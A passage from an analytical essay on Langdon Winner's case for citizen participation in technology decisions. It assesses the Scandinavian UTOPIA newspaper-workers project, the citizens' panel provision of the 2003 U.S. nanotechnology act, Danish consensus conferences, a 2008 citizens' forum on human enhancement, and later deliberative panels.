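Several newspapers tested TIPS, but the supplier ran short of capital before it had a finished product. It sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing. Ehn and the management researcher Richard Badham wrote in *Participatory Design and the Collective Designer* (2002) that the technology "never really made it to the market".

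Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden were considerably more likely to have kept their occupations than those in English-speaking countries, but he gives no figures. The UTOPIA system itself can't have saved many jobs, since hardly anyone used it. Its published requirements may have helped, because unions took them into negotiations. But the Joint Regulation Act and Sweden's powerful unions may also have protected jobs, and nobody seems to have compared newspapers that used the requirements with newspapers that didn't.

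The methods spread furthest. In *Users and computers*, Kyng (1996), another UTOPIA researcher, reports that Lotus and IBM were testing paper mock-ups of interfaces before they decided what the software would do, and that Nokia was trying out mock-ups of remote controls with television viewers. By 2000, according to Bødker and colleagues, most developers at least said they supported involving users early.

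This history gives a partial answer to Winner's question about the Macintosh. Two programs with similar menus can put different people in charge of the work. UTOPIA was meant to produce a tool for trained make-up workers. The desktop publishing software that spread from the mid-1980s let an office worker lay out a newsletter, which was close to what the union had feared. Commercial firms could supply an easy-to-use interface, but they had no particular reason to protect a craft. It isn't obvious that democracy required them to. Winner's own 1977 rule, that nonexperts should be able to understand a technology, favors the commercial program.

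### Did the workers learn what Winner hoped?

If citizen virtue comes from taking part, the graphic workers should have left the project more capable than they entered it. Bødker and colleagues write that union members came to know the advantages and drawbacks of the new technology at least as well as their employers did, and what to demand of it. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' own judgment, and they don't report any interviews or tests. It also seems much more likely to be true of the few who spent years in the laboratory than of a printer who got the newsletter in the mail.

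The repair shop in Örebro provides somewhat better evidence because a later project at the state railway revisited it. Ehn quotes that project's 1988 report, which found that the union still held the perspective it had developed during DEMOS and was using its agreement on computer systems in a real dialogue with management. The workers had evidently learned something that lasted, though the report also credits a new managing director whose ideas about efficient organization largely overlapped with the union's.

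In Oslo, more than one knowledgeable person told Winner that participation had been a central concern a decade earlier but was no longer much of one. One explanation was that most people find the inner workings of technical systems too boring. The Norwegian groups had given up at least four to six hours a week. People will do that when a computer is about to take over their job, but probably not for every system that affects them.

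### Strong unions, labor law and public money

An obvious objection to UTOPIA as a model is that it could have happened almost nowhere else. Lundin thinks it probably wouldn't have happened without the network of public agencies and labor-friendly organizations that paid for it or agreed to be its customers. Ehn concedes that even in Scandinavia, ordinary business lacks the conditions such a process needs.

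Ehn nevertheless blames the project's failures on the limited resources of small countries, not on the model. His explanation is only half convincing. Any supplier can run out of capital, but the model makes investors harder to find because the supplier has to build for workers and sell to their employers.

The dockworkers' case suggests that a strong union isn't enough either. Their union could win strikes, but it had no legal right to early information, no researchers and no public money for building an alternative. Winner wondered what the alternative would have been, since moving freight efficiently requires huge ships, huge containers and computer-controlled cranes. Participation in design helps most when there is more than one workable design, as there was for newspaper pages.

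Political support can also disappear. In *Designing Democracy*, an earlier version of his study, Lundin (2005) sees the start of its decline in the employee funds that Swedish unions promoted and a Social Democratic government introduced in 1983. The funds were far more controversial than UTOPIA, and a non-socialist government converted them into research foundations in 1994. By 2000, Bødker and colleagues were describing unions that had to compete with management for their members' loyalty.

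They also describe a less demanding way for unions to influence technology. TCO, the Swedish confederation of professional employees, began certifying computer equipment, and soon more than 100 million people worldwide were using computers or screens with its label. Most of them didn't know that a Swedish union was behind it. The label required a strong organization in only one country, because manufacturers found that it helped sales. But it certifies only equipment and doesn't give workers any say in how their work is organized.

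### When the methods traveled without the politics

Much of the later criticism comes from the designers themselves. Kyng complains that participatory design researchers often lose sight of whose interests a project supports. Ehn and Badham say that companies turned the approach into "a form of soft technocracy", in which involving users is simply a good way to develop software.

Steen (2011), in *Upon Opening the Black Box of Participatory Design*, gives a candid example from his own work. During their first workshop, police officers helped his team identify four problems. The team then picked the one that best suited its existing ambition to develop a telecom application. Steen's remedy is for designers to reflect more on the ethics of their work. That would help, but the officers still couldn't have made the team take up the other three problems, whereas a union with a right to negotiate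 might have.

Bødker and colleagues offer a more cheerful reply. They admit that work in the early 1980s "did not really become more 'rewarding'", but say production later changed in the direction the unions had wanted, with management's strong support. Ehn, who co-wrote that assessment, wrote with Badham two years later that production had not changed in the radical way the movement had proposed, and that work had become both more rewarding and more stressful. The two statements are compatible if managers gave workers more varied tasks but kept the power to decide, which is roughly what Ehn had earlier said about Volvo's celebrated factory at Kalmar.

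### Is a worker a citizen?

Winner calls a say in design a right of citizenship, but the graphic workers had one because they belonged to a trade, which they were there to defend. Göransdotter points out that designing tools for experts effectively kept unskilled workers out of the profession. Nobody in the project represented people who might have wanted a job in newspaper production but lacked the training. She also notes that the UTOPIA project never questioned industrial growth and expressed hope in its final report for increased exports.

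Journalists had interests of their own, since a computer could move page make-up from the composing room to the newsroom. Ehn feared that the lack of cooperation between the unions, more than the owners or the vendors, might determine the project's outcome. He maintained that some solutions would harm neither profession, but graphic workers and journalists would have had to agree on them first.

His team had also rejected the idea that people in a company share the same goals. It saw the conflict between workers and management as real and sided with the workers. Winner's good citizens, by contrast, listen to people who disagree with them and look for common ground. Someone who bargains hard on behalf of printers may gain political skill without ever asking what would be best for journalists or readers.

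Ehn would answer that a union has to work out what it wants before it can cooperate on equal terms, and this seems right for a workplace where the employer has the final word. Democracies also let people organize around their interests without considering them bad citizens. But it is a problem when one organized group settles a matter that affects others. The graphic workers acted as citizens in claiming a share of the power over their working lives, but they had no mandate to decide for the public what a newspaper system should be.

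The newspaper workers also had advantages that most citizens lack when a new technology is introduced. They knew the work better than the designers did, so a cardboard mock-up of a printer was enough to draw out their knowledge. They also had a union that could take their requirements to an employer who was legally required to negotiate.

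## Citizens' panels on nanotechnology

Nanotechnology makes materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, where familiar substances can behave differently. Its early products included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. When Congress took up the subject in 2003, few people had a trade to defend, and most of those the technology might affect had never heard of it. Winner proposed including such people in decisions about it by choosing some of them much as courts choose jurors. Congress enacted a version of his idea within eight months, and a group of universities tried it in 2008.

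### What Winner told Congress

While considering H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology research, the House Committee on Science held a hearing on April 9, 2003. The hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), contains testimony from Winner, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the chemist Vicki Colvin, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that educates people about nanotechnology.

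Winner said that the promoters of a new technology usually speak first and loudest. They often call it inevitable, which suggests that it is too late for anyone else to negotiate. He thought this approach had backfired with nuclear power and genetically modified crops, because the planners neglected public doubts until the support they were counting on collapsed.

He then gave the committee three questions for deciding which research deserved public money. The first was whether the country should keep trying to conquer nature when it could work with nature instead. As a warning, he cited the Atlantic cod, which better fishing boats had "conquered" so thoroughly that it was disappearing from the nets. The second was whether new tools should determine what society wants. Winner complained that researchers had a powerful technique and were looking for uses for it, in medicine or the defense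 budget, when they should have started from the country's needs. The third was whether it is wise to experiment with applications whose effects nobody can undo.

The complaint about tools in search of a use would also have counted against the laser, which physicists built before anyone knew what most of its uses would be. And Colvin's own center was already developing nanoparticles that find and kill cancer cells.

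Reversibility is a more usable test. Winner held that a technology is better if people can reverse its effects, and he wanted researchers to try new materials on a limited scale before releasing them. A coating sealed inside a machine can be scrapped with the machine, but particles in sunscreen wash off into lakes. Colvin told the committee that people were already exposed to nanoparticles in cosmetics and that scientists knew very little about the long-term effects.

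The reversibility test isn't enough on its own, though. Doctors eradicated smallpox because they wanted an irreversible result, and a patient who dies waiting for a treatment has also suffered an irreversible harm. Reversibility is a good reason to proceed in stages, but it doesn't determine when the benefits justify an irreversible step.

The bill already provided for research on ethical and societal concerns. Winner welcomed this but advised against a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act" that would create a new, federally funded profession. He feared, as he had earlier about values experts, that its members would grow too cozy with the scientists and stick to comfortable questions. He said bioethicists have a lot to say about many fascinating things but rarely say "no".

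Winner instead proposed small panels of ordinary people with no stake in the outcome. They would study documents, question researchers, listen to arguments from several sides, deliberate, and write reports with policy advice. He suggested they begin by asking whether military uses of nanotechnology would make Americans safer and whether industrial uses would create or eliminate jobs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was already funding experiments with such panels, and Winner asked Congress to build on those experiments.

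These were odd questions to start with, because answering either requires a forecast. Winner had just said that he knew too little to judge the scenarios and doubted that anyone knew enough. A panel of lay people couldn't have made better forecasts. It could have said which risks to jobs or safety were acceptable and what evidence it wanted before the government spent more, questions better suited to citizens.

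The panels also resemble juries only in part. Winner proposed selecting their members as courts select jurors, but he did not give the panels the power to decide an issue the way a jury's verdict usually settles a case.

### How the members reacted

Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, was the most hostile. He thought the witnesses wanted to put sociology and literature majors in charge of the engineers, and he predicted that panels would give a forum to the "nuts" who had stirred up opposition to modified crops in Europe. He also distrusted people who claim to know the public interest. Winner replied that this was why he wanted ordinary people on the panels. That was a good answer to the complaint about sociologists, but not to Rohrabacher's worry that more discussion would mean more delay.

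Several committee members liked public discussion because they hoped it would prevent a backlash. Nick Smith of Michigan wanted a broader evaluation so that good research wouldn't stall. Gil Gutknecht of Minnesota thought the developers of modified crops had sold them well to farmers but badly to consumers. Winner had encouraged this view by citing technologies that backfired. It was a shrewd argument to make to a committee that wanted the research to succeed, but if the purpose of a panel is to win acceptance, a panel that advises against a technology has failed.

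David Wu of Oregon came closer to Winner's principle. He said that being a scientist or engineer doesn't give a person a stronger vote on what society should explore.

Mike Honda, a California Democrat and co-author of the bill, said that advice to government often "gets lost in the wash" and asked how to get the government to follow it. Winner answered that scientific and engineering elites shouldn't be the only advisers, which didn't address Honda's question.

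### How the panels got into the law

The bill went back to the committee on May 1. According to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas moved to require the program's advisory committee to convene panels of people without technical expertise. The members defeated her amendment by voice vote. They also rejected a proposal to reserve 5% of the money for research on societal and ethical implications.

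Johnson tried again on the House floor six days later. In the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), she argued that public involvement would reduce suspicion among people who don't know what is going on, and that taxpayers would be paying for the research. This time she evidently succeeded. In a note written on May 9 and printed in the newsletter NetFuture (Talbott and Winner, 2003), Winner reported that "much to everybody's surprise" the bill the House had passed included the panels.

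The panels nearly dropped out of the bill again. Winner wrote on his blog, Technopolis, that the idea had met criticism in Congress, including the claim, which he considered mistaken, that earlier attempts at citizen participation had been ineffective. Over the summer he heard that the Senate had cut the language on panels. But the bill the Senate passed contains it, and the House accepted that bill. NIH's legislative summary, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, dates the two votes to November 18 and 20 and President Bush's signature to December 3.

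Section 2(b)(10)(D) of the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Public Law 108-153, 2003) requires the national program to gather public input through regular discussions. It lists citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events as possible formats, to be used "as appropriate". Winner believed this was something of a first in American lawmaking and called it one small step for American democracy.

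It was a small step because the wording gives officials so much discretion. The discussions are mandatory, but panels are only one example of how to hold them. An agency could reasonably argue that a museum exhibit with a question period was an educational event and that nothing more was appropriate. Johnson's defeated amendment would have made that argument harder, since it required panels.

The act partly answers Honda. Under section 2(c)(10), the council that oversees the program must "take into consideration" any suggestions from the public discussions, but it doesn't have to reply to them or explain why it rejects them. The advisory panel that reviews the program consists mainly of people from universities and industry.

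Congress also gave the program conflicting aims. The same list of duties includes speeding up the private sector's use of nanotechnology and ensuring American leadership. The act authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies but set aside no money for citizens' panels.

The paragraph on ethical concerns also includes the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence or to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". This concern probably originated with Brad Sherman of California, who asked each witness at the hearing how long it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin 45 and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner said he hoped it would never happen and wondered why the public should pay for it. The committee later adopted Sherman's amendment on "non-human intelligence" at the meeting where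 it rejected Johnson's panels.

The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023), a compilation with amendments through December 2022, still includes the clause on public discussions.

### The Danish model

The act used the term "consensus conferences," which already had another meaning in the United States. Winner passed on a warning from Richard Sclove, a longtime advocate of citizens' panels, that the National Institutes of Health held consensus conferences that were very different from Denmark's open citizens' meetings. Winner feared an imitation of the Danish meetings that would consult only experts and special interests.

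The Danish Board of Technology, which Parliament set up in the 1980s, developed the citizens' version of the consensus conference. In a typical conference, the Board invited a random sample of adults to apply and chose about 14 applicants with a mix of ages, occupations and regions. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject and writing questions, and it helped choose the experts who would answer them. The panel questioned the experts in public, then withdrew to write a report that all its members could accept. The experts could correct errors of fact but couldn't change the conclusions.

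This procedure gives lay people more control than Winner described in his testimony, because they help set the agenda. A panel on nanotechnology could have asked who would be liable if a sunscreen turned out to be harmful, instead of taking up his questions about weapons and jobs.

The conferences also reached people with power. After the first one, in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, the Danish Parliament declined to fund genetic engineering of animals under a national research program. Parliament didn't have to heed the reports, but it had created the Board, and legislators knew when a report was coming.

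### The forum of March 2008

The largest American trial was the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University ran with NSF money. Its subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related fields to improve people's bodies or minds beyond ordinary health. Patrick Hamlett, Michael Cobb and David Guston, who organized the forum, published a report on it the same year.

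University teams convened panels at six sites, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. They advertised for volunteers and chose a roughly representative mix of the applicants. Accounts differ on how many people took part, but the best figure is the one in the organizers' own report, 74, or about 12 per site.

Participants received a 61-page background document and met face to face at their own site for a weekend. During the rest of the month they joined nine two-hour online sessions with the groups at the other sites, where they typed questions and comments to each other and to experts. They met in person again for a final weekend, and the group at each site wrote its own report.

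The groups tended to want effective regulation, better public information and fair access to the new technologies. They generally gave treating disease priority over improving healthy people. That is a real choice about research money, and it differs from what an enthusiast such as Kurzweil would choose, although a critic could say that a sensible civil servant would have quickly reached the same moderate conclusions.

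The organizers also surveyed the participants, and the share who thought the benefits of human enhancement would outweigh the risks fell from 82% before the forum to 66% after it. If all 74 people answered both times, that is a net change of about 12 people. A clear majority were still optimistic, so the forum hardly turned the participants against technology, which Rohrabacher might have feared it would do.

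After a month of reading and discussion, participants also knew more about the subject. The surveys asked about political confidence too, which is closer to Winner's idea of citizen virtue. But people can feel more capable without having become so, and a questionnaire given at the end of the last weekend can't show whether they attended a council meeting or read a draft regulation a year later.

Because the forum had no control group, its results can show that these people changed their minds but not exactly why. They may have reacted to the background document, the experts, each other or something in the news that March. A better test would recruit twice as many volunteers and assign half of them at random to a waiting list. A third group could receive only the document. If its members became just as cautious, the reading would explain the shift and the meetings would seem an unnecessary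 expense.

### Could panels become routine?

Money is probably the smallest difficulty. A forum at six sites needs staff, facilitators, meeting rooms and payments to participants. If these cost half a million dollars, the total would be roughly 0.06% of the about $810 million that the act authorized for nanotechnology in 2005 alone.

The time required of participants is harder to reduce. The online sessions took 18 hours, and the two weekends could easily have added 30 more. A nurse on night shifts or a single parent may be unable to give that much time, and those who can are likely to be more interested in the subject than their neighbors are. The organizers paid participants and selected for diversity, which can balance a panel by age and race but not by interest in the subject. Courts address the same problem by making jury service compulsory, but few people would accept compulsory service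 on a panel about human enhancement.

A panel also depends on whoever writes its briefing. In his testimony, Winner described nanotechnologists as "godlike spirits" who would read the values of Happy Meals and botox into the material universe, and he called research on posthumans ghoulish. The testimony is funny, but a panel that read only this could hardly have made up its own mind freely, and an industry brochure would have been no better. The organizers sensibly had experts vet their briefing and let participants question specialists. But the organizers, rather than the participants, still chose the subject, and Danish panels didn't choose theirs either.

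Groups can also push their members toward an opinion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people who deliberate together often end up with a more extreme version of what most of them already thought. Hamlett and Cobb replied in a 2006 article, based on earlier panels, that trained facilitators and a structured procedure can prevent this. The 2008 result supports their claim. Most participants began as optimists, so Sunstein's effect should have made the groups more optimistic, but they became less so. This doesn't rule out subtler pressure, since the last dissenter on a panel that has to agree on a report by Sunday afternoon has a strong reason to give in.

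The most serious weakness was that nobody in government had to do anything with the six reports. A university center had convened the panels, and no agency was waiting for their advice. Guston later defended the forum as a way to build the country's capacity for public engagement. That is fair for a first national trial, since an agency is unlikely to rely on a method nobody has tried at that scale. But someone who gives up a month of evenings and never hears what became of the report could reasonably decide not to volunteer again.

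### Do governments follow the advice?

Denmark's experience shows that a link to a parliament can also be fragile. In late 2011 a new government led by the Social Democrats decided to end the Board's public funding, and in 2012 the Board became an independent nonprofit foundation that has to find its own projects and clients. This fits poorly with Winner's hypothesis that social democracies leave more room for such institutions. The Board had been a public body for about 25 years, slightly longer than the Office of Technology Assessment in Washington lasted before a similar budget decision closed it.

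Citizens' panels in general have become more common since then. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, collected examples in *Catching the Deliberative Wave* (2020). It had follow-up information on 55 of them, and in about three-quarters of these the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. This figure probably overstates the panels' influence. Authorities that follow advice have more reason to keep records of it, and they may commission panels mainly on matters where they are already willing to act. A recommendation also counts as carried out if the government would have done the same without the panel.

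A French decision in 2025 is stronger evidence because the question was contentious and the result is easy to check. The government had asked a convention of 184 citizens, drawn by lot, whether to change the law on the end of life. They met over nine weekends, and in 2023 about three-quarters of them favored allowing some form of assisted dying. In May 2025 the National Assembly passed a bill to allow it, by 305 votes to 199. Opinion polls had long shown majority support, so the convention may have changed the bill's timing and details more than its direction.

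Unlike the American forum, the French convention had a specific question from the prime minister and a promise from the president to respond, and it delivered its answer while legislators could still use it. The nanotechnology act would have allowed a similar process without amendment. The program's coordination office could have asked a panel whether to fund research on human enhancement and published a reply before the next budget.
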